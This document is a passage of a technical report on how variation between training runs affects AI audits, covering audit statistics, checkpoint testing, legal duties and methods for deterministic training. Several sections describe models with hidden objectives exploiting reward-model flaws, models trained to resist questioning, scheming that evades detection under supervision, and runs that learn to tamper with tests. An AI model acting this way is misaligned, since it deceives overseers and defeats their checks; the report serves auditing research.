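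A sparse autoencoder gave a more promising result. Marks and colleagues had used one trained partly on the synthetic documents, but Sheshadri and colleagues used a ready-made one built for the original Llama model. One of its features was active both when the fine-tuned model exploited the reward model's flaws and when it processed the documents describing those flaws. In the original model, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including text about AI. An auditor who relied on that meaning could easily have missed its new role. Sheshadri and colleagues did not repeat the game with human teams, so they could not tell whether the feature would have helped anyone find the hidden objective.

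Neither this replication nor the transfer experiments above measured how run-to-run variation affects the time an audit takes or its chance of success. Researchers could measure this by using one recipe to train several models with a hidden objective, changing only the seed. Some teams would audit run B with the tools and notes from a successful audit of run A, while others would start from scratch. Repeating this experiment with a recipe whose runs are more alike would show whether convergence saves auditors time, and whether teams that reuse findings are more likely to miss a flaw that only B has.

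## Deciding how many runs to audit

Findings and tools from one run often fail to carry over to another, so an auditor who wants to make a claim about a training recipe has to examine several of its runs. The number depends mainly on how rare faulty runs are and how often the audit would miss the fault.

### Faults that a run either has or lacks

Suppose a recipe produces a faulty run with probability p, and each run is independent of the others. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so k runs all come out clean with probability

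(1 − p)^k

If one run in ten is faulty (p = 0.1), ten audited runs will all be clean 35% of the time, so an auditor who finds nothing wrong in ten runs can't rule out that fault rate. It takes 29 runs to bring the chance of seeing only clean runs below 5%.

The same formula shows how large p could be after a series of clean audits. For each number of clean audits, the table gives the value of p at which a series that long would happen only 5% of the time.

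| Clean runs | Upper limit on the share of faulty runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For larger numbers of runs, the limit is roughly 3/k. Few studies of large models have close to as many runs as the lower rows of the table. If a fault affects one run in five, there is still about an 11% chance (0.8^10) that all ten of the 7-billion-parameter runs by Madaan and colleagues would lack it. However, a single faulty run proves that the recipe can produce the fault.

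Auditing many runs also takes time. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations of serious risks. At that pace, one team would need 580 business days, or more than two years, to examine 29 runs one after another, so most runs could get only automated tests.

### Audits that miss faults

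The formula assumes that the audit always finds the fault. If it finds the fault in a faulty run with probability s, the chance that all k runs look clean is

(1 − ps)^k

With p = 0.1 and s = 0.6, the auditor needs 49 runs instead of 29 to bring this chance below 5%.

Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that misses are independent. An audit method may miss a certain kind of fault in every run. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the method works on the fault and a 40% chance that it never does. The probability that 29 runs all look clean is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9^29, or 43%, compared with 17% if the misses were independent. No number of runs can bring it below 40%. Two questioning methods stopped working almost entirely after Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model to resist questioning, and trying the same methods on more runs of that recipe would probably have achieved little.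 An auditor in this position gains more from trying a different method than from auditing another run.

Audits can also raise false alarms. If an audit wrongly flags 2% of clean runs, it will flag at least one of 29 clean runs 44% of the time. The auditor should retest any flagged run with new prompts before concluding that the recipe is at fault.

### Traits measured as a rate

Many audit results are rates, such as the share of jailbreak prompts that succeed. To estimate a recipe's average rate, an auditor can test k runs on m prompts each. If every run gets its own random selection of prompts, the variance of the estimate is

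σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km)

Here σ_b is the standard deviation of the true rate across runs, and σ_w is the standard deviation of single results within a run. If jailbreaks succeed 20% of the time, σ_w is about 40 percentage points, since each attempt counts as either 0 or 100. The table assumes that σ_b is 5 points.

| Runs | Prompts per run | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 |
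| 5 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 100 | 1.4 |

More prompts on one run can't reduce the error below 5 points, because they only measure that run more precisely. Auditing five runs reduces the between-run part of the error to 5/√5, or 2.2 points. Even with a fixed total of 100 prompts, spreading them over five runs gives a smaller error than using them all on one.

Runs cost far more than prompts, however. For a fixed budget, the best number of prompts per run is

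m = (σ_w/σ_b) · √(cost of a run / cost of a prompt)

If a run costs 10,000 times as much as a prompt, this gives 8 × 100 = 800 prompts per run. Once a developer has paid for a run, it makes sense to test it thoroughly.

Auditors often give every run the same prompts, which makes the runs easier to compare. But if those prompts are unusually hard, they are hard for every run, and adding runs doesn't reduce that part of the error. If differences in difficulty between prompts account for half of σ_w², the standard error with five runs and the same 100 prompts is 3.8 points instead of 2.9.

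The auditor also has to estimate σ_b, and a few runs give only a rough estimate. If five runs have a between-run standard deviation of 5 points, and their rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is 3 to 14 points. Noise from the prompts also inflates the estimate. With 100 prompts per run, a true σ_b of 5 points would typically produce a standard deviation of about 6.4 points in the measured rates, so the auditor has to subtract σ_w²/m from the variance of those rates.

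Even a precise average for the recipe is a poor estimate of a single run's rate. If the auditor knows the average exactly, the rate of an untested run B will typically differ from it by about 5 points. If the average comes from five thoroughly tested runs, the standard error of the prediction is √(25 + 5), or about 5.5 points. Testing B itself on 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of only 1.3 points.

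### Clustered runs

When runs fall into clusters, an auditor first needs to know which clusters exist. The chance that an audit of k runs misses a cluster containing a share p of the runs is again (1 − p)^k. In Juneja and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT models, the smaller cluster contained 12% of the runs. An audit of five runs would miss a cluster of that size 53% of the time, and it would take 24 runs to bring the risk below 5%.

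If a quick test can tell the clusters apart, an auditor could sort 30 runs with it and then examine two or three from each cluster in depth. This wouldn't find a rare fault that isn't tied to any cluster, because only the runs in the deep audit count towards k for that fault.

### Small replicas

A developer may be able to afford only one run of a frontier recipe, but could train many smaller replicas. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples (European Commission, 2025). A replica with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data therefore takes about a hundredth of the full run's compute, and 29 such replicas take about 29%. With a thirtieth of each, 29 replicas take about 3%.

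Small replicas can be misleading because both the faults and the variation between runs can change with model size. According to the scaling law that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted, a model a tenth the size would have 20% to 58% more spread between runs, so replicas would overstate ordinary disagreement. They could also miss faults that require more capability than a small model has.

In *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), Apollo Research tested models from three companies for scheming, which means covertly pursuing misaligned goals. More capable models schemed more on average, but the results varied widely between tasks, and on some tasks the more capable models schemed significantly less. The models were trained with different recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it suggests that an auditor can't assume a rate measured on small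 replicas is too high or too low by a known amount.

Training replicas at several sizes would help, since a trend in the share of faulty runs might extend to the full model. Zhao and colleagues found such a trend in the share of successful runs in their arithmetic experiments, but they needed 200 models at each size to see it. A trend among small models can also fail to hold at the size of a frontier model.

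### Repeated fine-tuning from one base model

A developer can also keep the pretrained weights and repeat only the later training. If the next model will start from the same weights, this samples the variation that matters. The main limits are then the cost of the later training, which can be high when it includes a lot of reinforcement learning, and the number of runs needed to find a rare fault.

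Auditing many fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model works much less well for a claim about the whole recipe. Suppose 10% of pretraining runs lead to a fault that no later training removes. An auditor who checks 29 complete runs would miss it about 5% of the time. If the 29 models were instead fine-tuned from one pretrained model, the auditor would miss it 90% of the time, because all 29 inherit the same pretraining outcome and effectively count as one run for this fault.

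The jailbreak experiments by Chang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much variation this approach leaves out. They attributed about 32% of the variance in overall success to the pretraining run and 19% to the later seed. Among runs on the same data, repeating only the later training would therefore capture 19/51, or about 37%, of the variance. If complete runs had a standard deviation of 5 points, fine-tuned versions of one model would have a standard deviation of only 3.1 points. Averaging over any number of them would still leave an error from the choice of pretraining run, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. These figures are only a guide because the original shares were very uncertain.

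### Auditing the released weights

Testing the weights that customers will use avoids the need to extrapolate from another model. If the recipe produces faulty runs with probability p and the audit detects a fault with probability s, the chance that a model is faulty after it passes is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If a run has a 10% chance of having a problem (p = 0.1) and an audit would catch that problem 60% of the time (s = 0.6), a clean audit lowers the chance to 4.3%. Clean audits of other independent runs can also lower this chance, but only because p is usually unknown.

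The result also depends on how often the recipe produces faulty models. If half of its runs were faulty, a model that passed the same audit would still have a 29% chance of being faulty. An auditor who sees only the run that passed should ask how many earlier attempts failed.

A direct audit is weakest when the model hides the fault. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can escape detection at the end of training if it chooses its moments well enough to avoid obvious misbehaviour under supervision, and if people can't follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. The misaligned goal might be easier to see in earlier checkpoints, before training hides it. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, but considers it likely enough to justify looking.

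It proposes that outside evaluators examine a run in three ways:

- They test intermediate checkpoints, ideally with direct access so that they can follow up on surprising results.
- They inspect the fine-tuning data, the reinforcement-learning tasks and the model's answers during training.
- They review a record of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded.

Such an assessment can raise s, but it doesn't raise k. Ten checkpoints from one run share most of their history, so a fault that arises in one run in ten will be missing from all of them 90% of the time. An auditor can learn a lot from them about that run, but very little about what a different seed would have produced.

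The record of interventions also matters for the arithmetic. When a developer sees reward hacking, they may repair the faulty task and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or add training data to suppress the behaviour. Apollo warns that many such responses, each reasonable, can together train the model to look good on the developer's checks. If this reduced s from 0.6 to 0.2, passing the audit would lower the chance of a fault only from 10% to 8.2%.

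Direct audits also delay releases, because evaluators need the final or nearly final weights. Apollo notes that evaluators could assess the training run while training continues.

### Checkpoints as stand-ins for released models

Evaluators often test a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists the company's assessments for AI developers and what the company examined in each. The table shows some of these assessments.

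| Released model | What Apollo examined |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | An early snapshot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | A snapshot |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | A near-final checkpoint, "representative" of the release |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | A near-final checkpoint |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | A "representative final checkpoint", alongside earlier ones |

Treating a near-final checkpoint as representative assumes that the model's behavior changes little between that checkpoint and release. The GPT-5.3-Codex assessment could therefore be valid for the released model even if a second run of the same recipe would have produced a model that behaved quite differently.

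Apollo checked this assumption for Claude Opus 4 by comparing the early snapshot with the released model, and Anthropic let it publish the comparison. Both models took the same seven tests, each in two versions. In one version, the prompt told the model to pursue a goal at all costs. The other version gave the goal without this pressure or, in one test, gave no goal.

Without the pressure, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. With the pressure, the overall rate did not change significantly, though the released model did better on four tests and worse on three. Apollo originally intended the high-pressure version as a test of capability, but later concluded that both versions measure a mix of capability and inclination. The comparison fits the idea that late training changes what a model tends to do more than what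 it can do, but one pair of checkpoints can't establish this.

Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying the snapshot, without knowing how the company had trained it or what further safeguards it planned. Apollo later said it was unsure whether the advice had been right or too cautious. The snapshot was worse than the released model, so relying on it would have delayed the release unnecessarily. If late training had introduced a fault instead, an audit of the snapshot would have missed it.

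### What legal duties attach to

Laws and codes rarely refer to training runs. They attach duties to a model, to a version of it or to the company's procedures.

| Duty | What it attaches to |
|---|---|
| EU code: risk assessment and external evaluation | A model, throughout its development and use |
| California and Illinois: safety framework | The developer |
| California and Illinois: transparency report | Each new or substantially modified model |
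| Illinois: annual audit | The developer's compliance and internal controls |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pretraining run, and the provider's later development of it counts as part of the same model. It would therefore seem that a second fine-tuning run from the same weights belongs to the same model, while a second pretraining run from a new seed starts a new one.

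For a repeated fine-tuning run, the code of practice lets providers reuse the parts of an earlier risk assessment that are "still appropriate". It also treats further training that materially changes a model's capabilities or tendencies as a reason to update the model's report. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, they must complete the new assessment before releasing the changed model. An earlier finding is still appropriate only if it carries over to the new run, and the emergent-misalignment experiments suggest that fine-tuning runs can differ enough that it does not.

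A provider that repeats a pretraining run could try to use the code's exemption from external evaluation for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The model from the earlier run can serve as the reference if it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, the EU's AI Office has received the report on it, and there is no other reason to doubt its safety. The provider must also know enough about the reference model, but the code treats this condition as met for a company's own models. The conditions don't mention seeds or repeated training.

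Suppose a provider has measured a harmful-answer rate of 20% on run A and wants to rely on that figure for run B. If the between-run standard deviation is 5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 5√2, or 7.1 points. Assuming a normal distribution, B's rate will be less than 12 points above A's 95% of the time. The code's safety margin might therefore need to be 12 points, and the provider should plan for a rate of up to 32%. Even this margin may be too small if the runs form clusters, and measuring the rate on B would usually be simpler.

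If the reference model later loses its status, perhaps because someone finds a fault in it, the provider has six months to find another reference or carry out the assessments it skipped. Following the code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for these models the AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

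California relies more on the developer's own procedures. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model or "substantially modified version", including a summary of their risk assessments. Each developer's framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A model pretrained again from scratch would most naturally count as new, but a company could treat a repeated fine-tuning run as a minor change if its framework allowed this. The report doesn't have to include results from other runs or the number of attempts before the release.

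Illinois adopted similar duties in 2026 and added an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.

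This audit examines how the company manages risk, and it can stay valid when the company replaces a model's weights. It doesn't certify that any particular model is safe. The company could pass even if it based every risk assessment on a single run, as long as it had committed to nothing more in its framework. If it had committed to testing several runs, or to repeating its tests after every retraining, the auditor would have to check that it had done so.

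## Making runs more alike and what it costs

Instead of auditing more runs, a developer can try to make the runs differ less. One option is exact repetition, in which training again with the same seed gives identical weights. The developer in the first section who lost run A's weights to a storage fault could have recreated the same model this way, and every finding about it would still have applied. Exact repetition also lets an outsider verify how a developer made a model, but it doesn't show how models from other seeds would turn out. To make those models more alike, the developer has to change the training recipe.

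### Hardware noise and its effects

Fixing the seed does not make runs repeat exactly, because of the GPU rounding differences described in the first section. In one experiment in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, these differences made the weights of otherwise identical runs diverge within 100 steps.

*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang et al., 2022) compared this hardware noise with the effect of the seed, using ResNet-50 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with five runs per condition. Runs disagreed on 14.68% of the test images when they shared a seed but used ordinary GPU arithmetic, and on 14.89% when they used different seeds and deterministic arithmetic. Hardware noise alone therefore caused about as much disagreement as changing the seed, although accuracy barely varied between runs (the standard deviation was at most 0.1 percentage points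 in both conditions).

Results for small groups varied more between runs. In a set of celebrity photographs, the classifiers had to detect an attribute that few of the men had. The share of these men they missed varied 4.6 times as much as the share they missed among everyone with the attribute. Much of this could be due to group size. Men made up 5.7% of the training photographs with the attribute, and results for a group that small would vary about 4.2 times as much (1/√0.057) if the test set was similar and the errors were independent. Group size explains less of the variation for older people. Their accuracy varied up to 3.3 times as much as overall accuracy, while about 2.1 times would be expected from group size alone.

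Zhuang and colleagues also measured how much GPU time deterministic arithmetic adds, using GPUs that are now several generations old. Ten common image networks took 1% to 111% more time on the oldest GPU. A network with unusually large filters took 7.5 times as long on that GPU, and 2.4 and 2.0 times as long on two newer ones.

### Deterministic training of language models

*DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most operations in language models can be made deterministic with little loss of speed. The main exception is the backward pass of attention, which calculates gradients. Many parts of the GPU each compute a share of the same gradient and add it to a running total. Normally each part adds its share as soon as it finishes, so the order varies. In deterministic mode, the parts add their shares in a fixed order, so those that finish early have to wait. This lowered the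 speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9%.

Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work so that its parts spent less time waiting. Their best schedules made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. A whole transformer block, including the forward pass, ran about 5% faster on average.

The slowdown in a full training run depends on how much of its time goes to this operation. A 37.9% drop in speed makes the operation take 1.61 times as long. If it normally accounts for 15% of training time, the run takes about 9% longer.

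DeepSeek made its V4 models' training deterministic by a different method. In the attention backward pass, each part of the GPU keeps its own total, and the computer then adds the totals in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overall slowdown as minimal. It also says that deterministic training helps engineers look for the cause of a sudden jump in the loss, because they can replay the run.

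### Letting outsiders verify a run

A run that repeats exactly on one type of GPU may still give different weights on another. An outsider with different hardware then can't tell whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from training data the developer kept secret. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every sum and the rounding of every operation across several types of processor. They also made each random number depend only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and kept the training data in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs.

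An auditor can start from a published checkpoint, replay a training step on a home computer, and compare the result with a published hash, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. The run had 80,957 steps, too many for one home computer, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. The volunteers would have to check nearly every step to rule out tampering. If they checked a random 1% of the steps, they would have a 1% chance of finding a single altered step.

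This kind of verification makes training much slower. On the 48 GPUs used for the run, ordinary software would have trained the same architecture 5.2 times as fast. On eight GPUs it was 6.8 times as fast, and 12.2 times as fast when Donaghy and colleagues didn't use 8-bit arithmetic to speed up their own training. The 8-bit arithmetic also raised OPEN-1B's loss, which after 400 billion tokens was about 0.2 higher than that of a version trained with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. OPEN-1B therefore gave the correct token about 18% less probability on a geometric average.

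The proof covers only the run the developer declares. A developer could train 20 models from different seeds, release the one that did best in an audit, and prove exactly how they made it. The auditor would still not know how the other 19 behaved.

### The same weights can give different answers

Auditors should check that each model gives repeatable answers before they attribute a difference between models to the seed. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the GPU divides up its sums. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems (2.5%).

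One remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, GPU programs that add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first implementation from the company Thinking Machines reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the loss to about 34%. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured losses of up to 74% on larger models. Its own method, which processes each prompt separately and pads the later batches to a constant size, gave 15% to 324% more throughput than the batch-invariant kernels.

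Xin and colleagues came closer to normal speed by keeping fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and holding constant the few settings that the server would otherwise choose according to the batch. Each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as on a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the servers' own deterministic modes.

These guarantees apply to a particular setup. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the GPU model, software, number format and division of work between GPUs all stayed the same. An auditor who repeats a test on a different GPU model may still get a different result.

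In reinforcement learning, the program that generates a model's answers and the program that updates its weights often calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. Xin and colleagues made these probabilities match exactly, which made each training step take up to 18% longer. Their run stayed stable, while one with standard settings collapsed. But they did only one run of each, so they could not rule out that another seed would have given a different result.

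### Averaging and distillation

Much of the evidence on making different seeds agree comes from Google's recommendation systems, and predates current language models. These systems estimate how likely a user is to click on an item. Shamir and Lin (2022), in *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, compared the predictions p and q of two runs with the relative difference

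2|p − q| / (p + q)

and averaged it over many examples. If one run predicts a 2.0% chance of a click and the other 2.4%, the relative difference is 18%.

In one system, single networks differed by 17% on average, and ensembles that averaged three networks differed by 12%. Averaging three independent predictions of the same quality should reduce the difference by a factor of √3, to about 10%. One possible reason for the shortfall is that developers usually make the networks in an ensemble smaller to limit total compute, and smaller networks may vary more.

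For these systems, ensembles were less accurate than a single network of the same total size. An ensemble of three full-size networks takes three times as much compute to train and run as one. An ensemble can also make a flaw rarer without removing it. If one of three language models gives a harmful answer 30% of the time and the others never do, choosing one of the three at random for each request gives that answer 10% of the time.

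Distillation avoids the need to run several models. The developer trains a "student" to reproduce the predictions of a "teacher", which can be an ensemble. Shamir and Lin explain that students of a reproducible ensemble can be nearly as reproducible as the ensemble and as accurate as a single model. Students of one teacher also tend to make similar predictions, but they can inherit the teacher's faults.

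In co-distillation, several models train side by side and learn from each other's predictions as well as from the data. For two models, A's loss might be

L_A + λ · KL(p_B‖p_A)

where L_A is the usual loss, the second term measures how far A's predictions are from B's, and λ sets how much agreement matters. B has a matching penalty. The developer trains both models but releases only one. According to Shamir and Lin, the released model varies between runs about as little as the ensemble would, but can be somewhat less accurate because each model has to compromise.

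*Pre-training under infinite compute* distilled an ensemble of language models into a model an eighth of its size, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss. Two models distilled this way could still give different answers, because equal losses don't guarantee agreement.

### Smooth activation functions

An activation function determines a neuron's output from its total input. The small networks earlier used ReLU, which is the function max(0, x). Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. If a neuron's input is 0.01 in one run and −0.01 in another, the neuron receives a gradient in the first run and none in the second, so a tiny difference can make the runs diverge from each other.

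Shamir, Lin and Coviello (2020), in *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks*, proposed a function called SmeLU, which replaces the corner with a curve:

- 0 for x ≤ −β
- (x + β)² / 4β for x between −β and β
- x for x ≥ β

The slope on the curve is (x + β)/2β. With β = 1, the slopes at the two inputs above are 0.505 and 0.495, so both neurons learn at nearly the same rate. A larger β spreads the change in slope over a wider range. If β is too large, the network becomes almost linear and loses accuracy.

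Shamir and colleagues tested SmeLU on a public dataset of advertising clicks, with 40 runs per setting, each with its own initial weights and data order. The table shows accuracy as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one. It also shows the average relative difference between a run's predictions and the mean of all the runs.

| Activation function | AUC | Relative difference |
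|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.781 | 36.3% |
| SmeLU, β = 1 | 0.783 | 30.5% |
| SmeLU, β = 2.5 | 0.787 | 22.5% |
| SmeLU, β = 4 | 0.787 | 22.8% |
| Swish, β = 1 | 0.766 | 45.3% |

SmeLU reduced the variation by more than a third and slightly improved accuracy. Part of the gain may come from preventing a few bad runs. The standard deviation of AUC fell from 0.0144 with ReLU to 0.0012 with SmeLU at β = 2.5, so some ReLU runs probably did much worse than the rest. Swish, another smooth function, did worse than ReLU on this dataset but better on Google's own data.

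In the system where single ReLU networks differed by 17%, single SmeLU networks differed by 7.5% and were as accurate as the three-network ensemble. In another system, replacing an ensemble with a SmeLU network made training 33% faster.

Language model developers probably can't expect a similar gain, because many of their models already use smooth functions. OPEN-1B and DeepSeek-V4 use SwiGLU, which is based on Swish. The Pythia models use another smooth function, GELU, and the kappa for agreement between their runs on multiple-choice questions was still only about 0.5.

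### Starting from the same weights

Giving every run the same random initial weights does little to make the runs more alike. On Google's data, it reduced the relative difference between ReLU networks from 13% to 12%. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the initial weights had a lasting influence on agents trained by reinforcement learning, but that fixing them alone did not greatly reduce the variation.

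Starting from the same pretrained model works much better, as Chang and colleagues' jailbreak tests showed. It also saves the cost of another pretraining run. But every model then inherits any fault in the shared weights. Shamir and Lin similarly warn that starting a new model from an old one may anchor it to a bad solution.

### Larger batches and smaller steps

In Geodesic's toy model of reinforcement learning, runs ended up more alike when each update used more sampled answers and changed the scores less. A rough calculation shows the cost. Suppose training consists of N updates with step size η, each based on G answers. The total amount of learning is roughly proportional to ηN. Each update adds random variation with a variance proportional to η²/G, so the total variance is proportional to

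N · η²/G = (ηN)² / (NG)

For a fixed amount of learning, the variance is inversely proportional to NG, the total number of sampled answers. Doubling the batch has the same effect as halving the step and taking twice as many steps. Either way, halving the standard deviation takes four times as many answers.

This calculation leaves out the feedback that makes an early lead grow. It also covers only differences between runs that are due to chance. If a model starts out more likely to tamper with tests than to solve the problem, and both behaviors earn the same reward, larger batches make every run more likely to end up tampering.

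### Replicable learning

Computer scientists have also studied how much data an algorithm needs to give the same answer reliably. In *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022), Impagliazzo, Lei, Pitassi and Sorrell considered a randomised algorithm A that receives a dataset S and a string of random choices r. The algorithm is ρ-replicable if, for every source of data,

Pr[ A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r) ] ≥ 1 − ρ

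where S₁ and S₂ are independent samples from that source. In other words, two people who collect their own data but use the same random choices get exactly the same result, except with probability ρ. An auditor comparing seeds faces the reverse situation, in which the data stay the same and the random choices change.

Suppose two teams estimate how often a model flatters its users, and the true rate is 0.5. Their estimates, from separate samples of answers, are 0.512 and 0.517. To get identical results, they agree on a grid of values 0.1 apart, shift it by a shared random amount, and round their estimates to the nearest grid value. If the grid includes 0.43 and 0.53, both teams report 0.53. If it includes 0.465 and 0.565, the boundary between them is 0.515, so one team reports 0.465 and the other reports 0.565.

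Two estimates a distance d apart fall on different sides of a boundary with probability d/0.1, or 5% in this example. With n answers each, the teams' estimates differ by 0.564/√n on average, so the chance of different results is about

5.64/√n

To keep the chance of different results at 5%, each team needs about 12,700 answers. The rounded result is then within 0.06 of the true rate at least 95% of the time. An ordinary estimate would need only about 270 answers to be that accurate, so exact agreement takes nearly 50 times as much data. Reducing the chance to 1% would take 25 times as many answers, or about 318,000.

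Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that replicable estimates unavoidably need more data. An ordinary estimate with error τ needs data in proportion to 1/τ², while a replicable one needs data in proportion to 1/(τ²ρ²), where ρ is the allowed probability that two runs with the same random seed but different samples give different results.

They also found replicable algorithms for other problems, such as finding common items in a dataset and learning simple classifiers. A neural network is much harder because it has so many weights. If the teams rounded each of 1,000 numbers separately and wanted a 95% chance that all of them matched, each number could have only about a 0.00005 chance of differing. That would take about a million times as much data as matching a single number, though better rounding schemes need less. The teams must also share their random choices. If they shifted their grids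 by different amounts, they would usually report different values, so the method doesn't make runs with different seeds agree.

### Limits for optimisation

Ahn and colleagues studied a case closer to training in *Reproducibility in Optimization* (2022). They asked how far apart two runs of an optimiser must end up if both have to get within ε of the lowest possible loss. They considered convex losses, which have no separate valleys for runs to get stuck in. For a smooth loss, T steps and random errors of size δ in the gradient, the smallest achievable squared distance between the runs is proportional to

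δ² / (Tε²)

Gradient descent shows where this comes from. If the slope is about ε, moving a distance of 1 with step size η takes about 1/(ηε) steps, so a run of T steps needs η to be about 1/(Tε). Random errors of about δ in each gradient add up over the run to a squared distance of about η²Tδ² = δ²/(Tε²). Halving the distance between two runs without losing accuracy therefore takes four times as many steps, as in the reinforcement-learning calculation.

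More steps don't help if the gradient errors are systematic, because such errors add up in the same direction. The limit is then proportional to δ²/ε², whatever the number of steps. If the loss has sharp corners, even very small random errors can keep two runs apart, because a tiny change can move a run across a corner, where the slope is different. This fits Shamir and colleagues' argument for smooth activation functions.

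Language models have non-convex losses, so two runs can also end in different low-loss regions. The limits for convex losses therefore probably understate how much computation it would take for two runs to produce similar language models.

### How the costs compare

The table sorts the costs of the main methods. "Speed" refers to the finished model.

| Method | Training compute | Data | Speed | Capability |
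|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism on one type of machine | Slightly more | Same | 4–17% slower per token if answers must also repeat | Same |
| Verification on any machine | 5 to 12 times as much | Same | Not measured | Lower for a fixed budget |
| Averaging k full-size models | k times as much | Same | k times the computation | Usually higher |
| Co-distilling k models | About k times as much | Same | Same | Sometimes lower |
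| Smooth activations | About the same | Same | About the same | Same or higher, if well tuned |
| Shared pretraining | Less | Same | Same | Same |
| Half the chance variation in reinforcement learning | About 4 times as much | 4 times as many sampled answers | Same | Same |

Smooth activations and shared pretraining can make runs with different seeds more alike without reducing accuracy. Most language models already use smooth activations, and shared pretraining doesn't reduce the variation between pretraining runs. Full-size ensembles don't reduce accuracy either, but they need extra computation that could have been used for a larger model or more training.

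With a fixed budget, slower training also means less capability, because the model sees fewer tokens. Donaghy and colleagues found that OPEN-1B's loss on new text followed

L = 3.44 · T^−0.050

where T is the number of training tokens in billions. If the trend continued, 5.2 times as many tokens would have lowered the loss by about 0.20. That is roughly what the model lost by using 8-bit arithmetic, so its verifiability cost it about 0.4 in total. By the same formula, the estimated 9% slowdown from deterministic training on one type of GPU would raise the loss by only about 0.01.

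## Deciding whether to give up capability for similar runs

When making runs more alike costs capability, the developer has to decide whether the similarity is worth the loss.

### What similar runs are worth

The most direct benefit of similar runs is that an auditor can reuse findings and tools from one run on the next. But this saves money only when the developer releases models from several runs and each model would have needed an audit. Reusing findings is also risky when the runs differ in rare behaviour, because an auditor who trusts the old findings will search less carefully for new faults.

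Similar runs also make small experiments more informative. Suppose a developer compares two methods of safety training on small models, with n runs of each. If scores have a standard deviation of σ between runs, the standard error of the measured difference is σ√(2/n). Reducing that error to 1 percentage point takes 50 runs of each method if σ is 5 points, but only 13 if σ is 2.5 points. The developer still has to assume that the method that works better on small models will work better on the large one, and making the small runs more similar doesn't test that assumption.

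Hebbar and Hubinger suggest a third benefit in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*: low path dependence would make differences in alignment between laboratories less worrying, because small changes to a recipe would not affect the result much. With high path dependence, laboratories might have to copy a safe recipe very exactly. But if alignment and capability depend on the same details, a careless copy would also be less capable, and the laboratory would notice.

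Agreement between seeds doesn't establish that a recipe is safe to copy, though, because a copy usually changes more than the seed. A commenter under the post described a small network trained on toy data. Penalizing large weights for about 100 early steps gave it a different decision boundary, which lasted at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed. The commenter argued that almost every seed could lead to one outcome while a simple change to the training leads to another. And if the original recipe has a fault that nobody has found, every laboratory that copies it successfully will reproduce the fault.

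### Checks in the middle of training

High path dependence may make mid-training checks more reliable, because what forms early tends to last. Hebbar and Hubinger give the example of a model that can develop either a component that makes it accept correction or one that makes it deceptive, but not both. An auditor who found the component for accepting correction partway through training could then expect it to remain in the finished model.

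This persistence would be useful if auditors could read a model's goals only while the model was still fairly simple. It would also make early corrections more effective. With low path dependence, adversarial training halfway through might make only a shallow change that later training removes. But low path dependence would let researchers predict the result from general biases of the training process, such as a bias toward small circuits, without following each run step by step.

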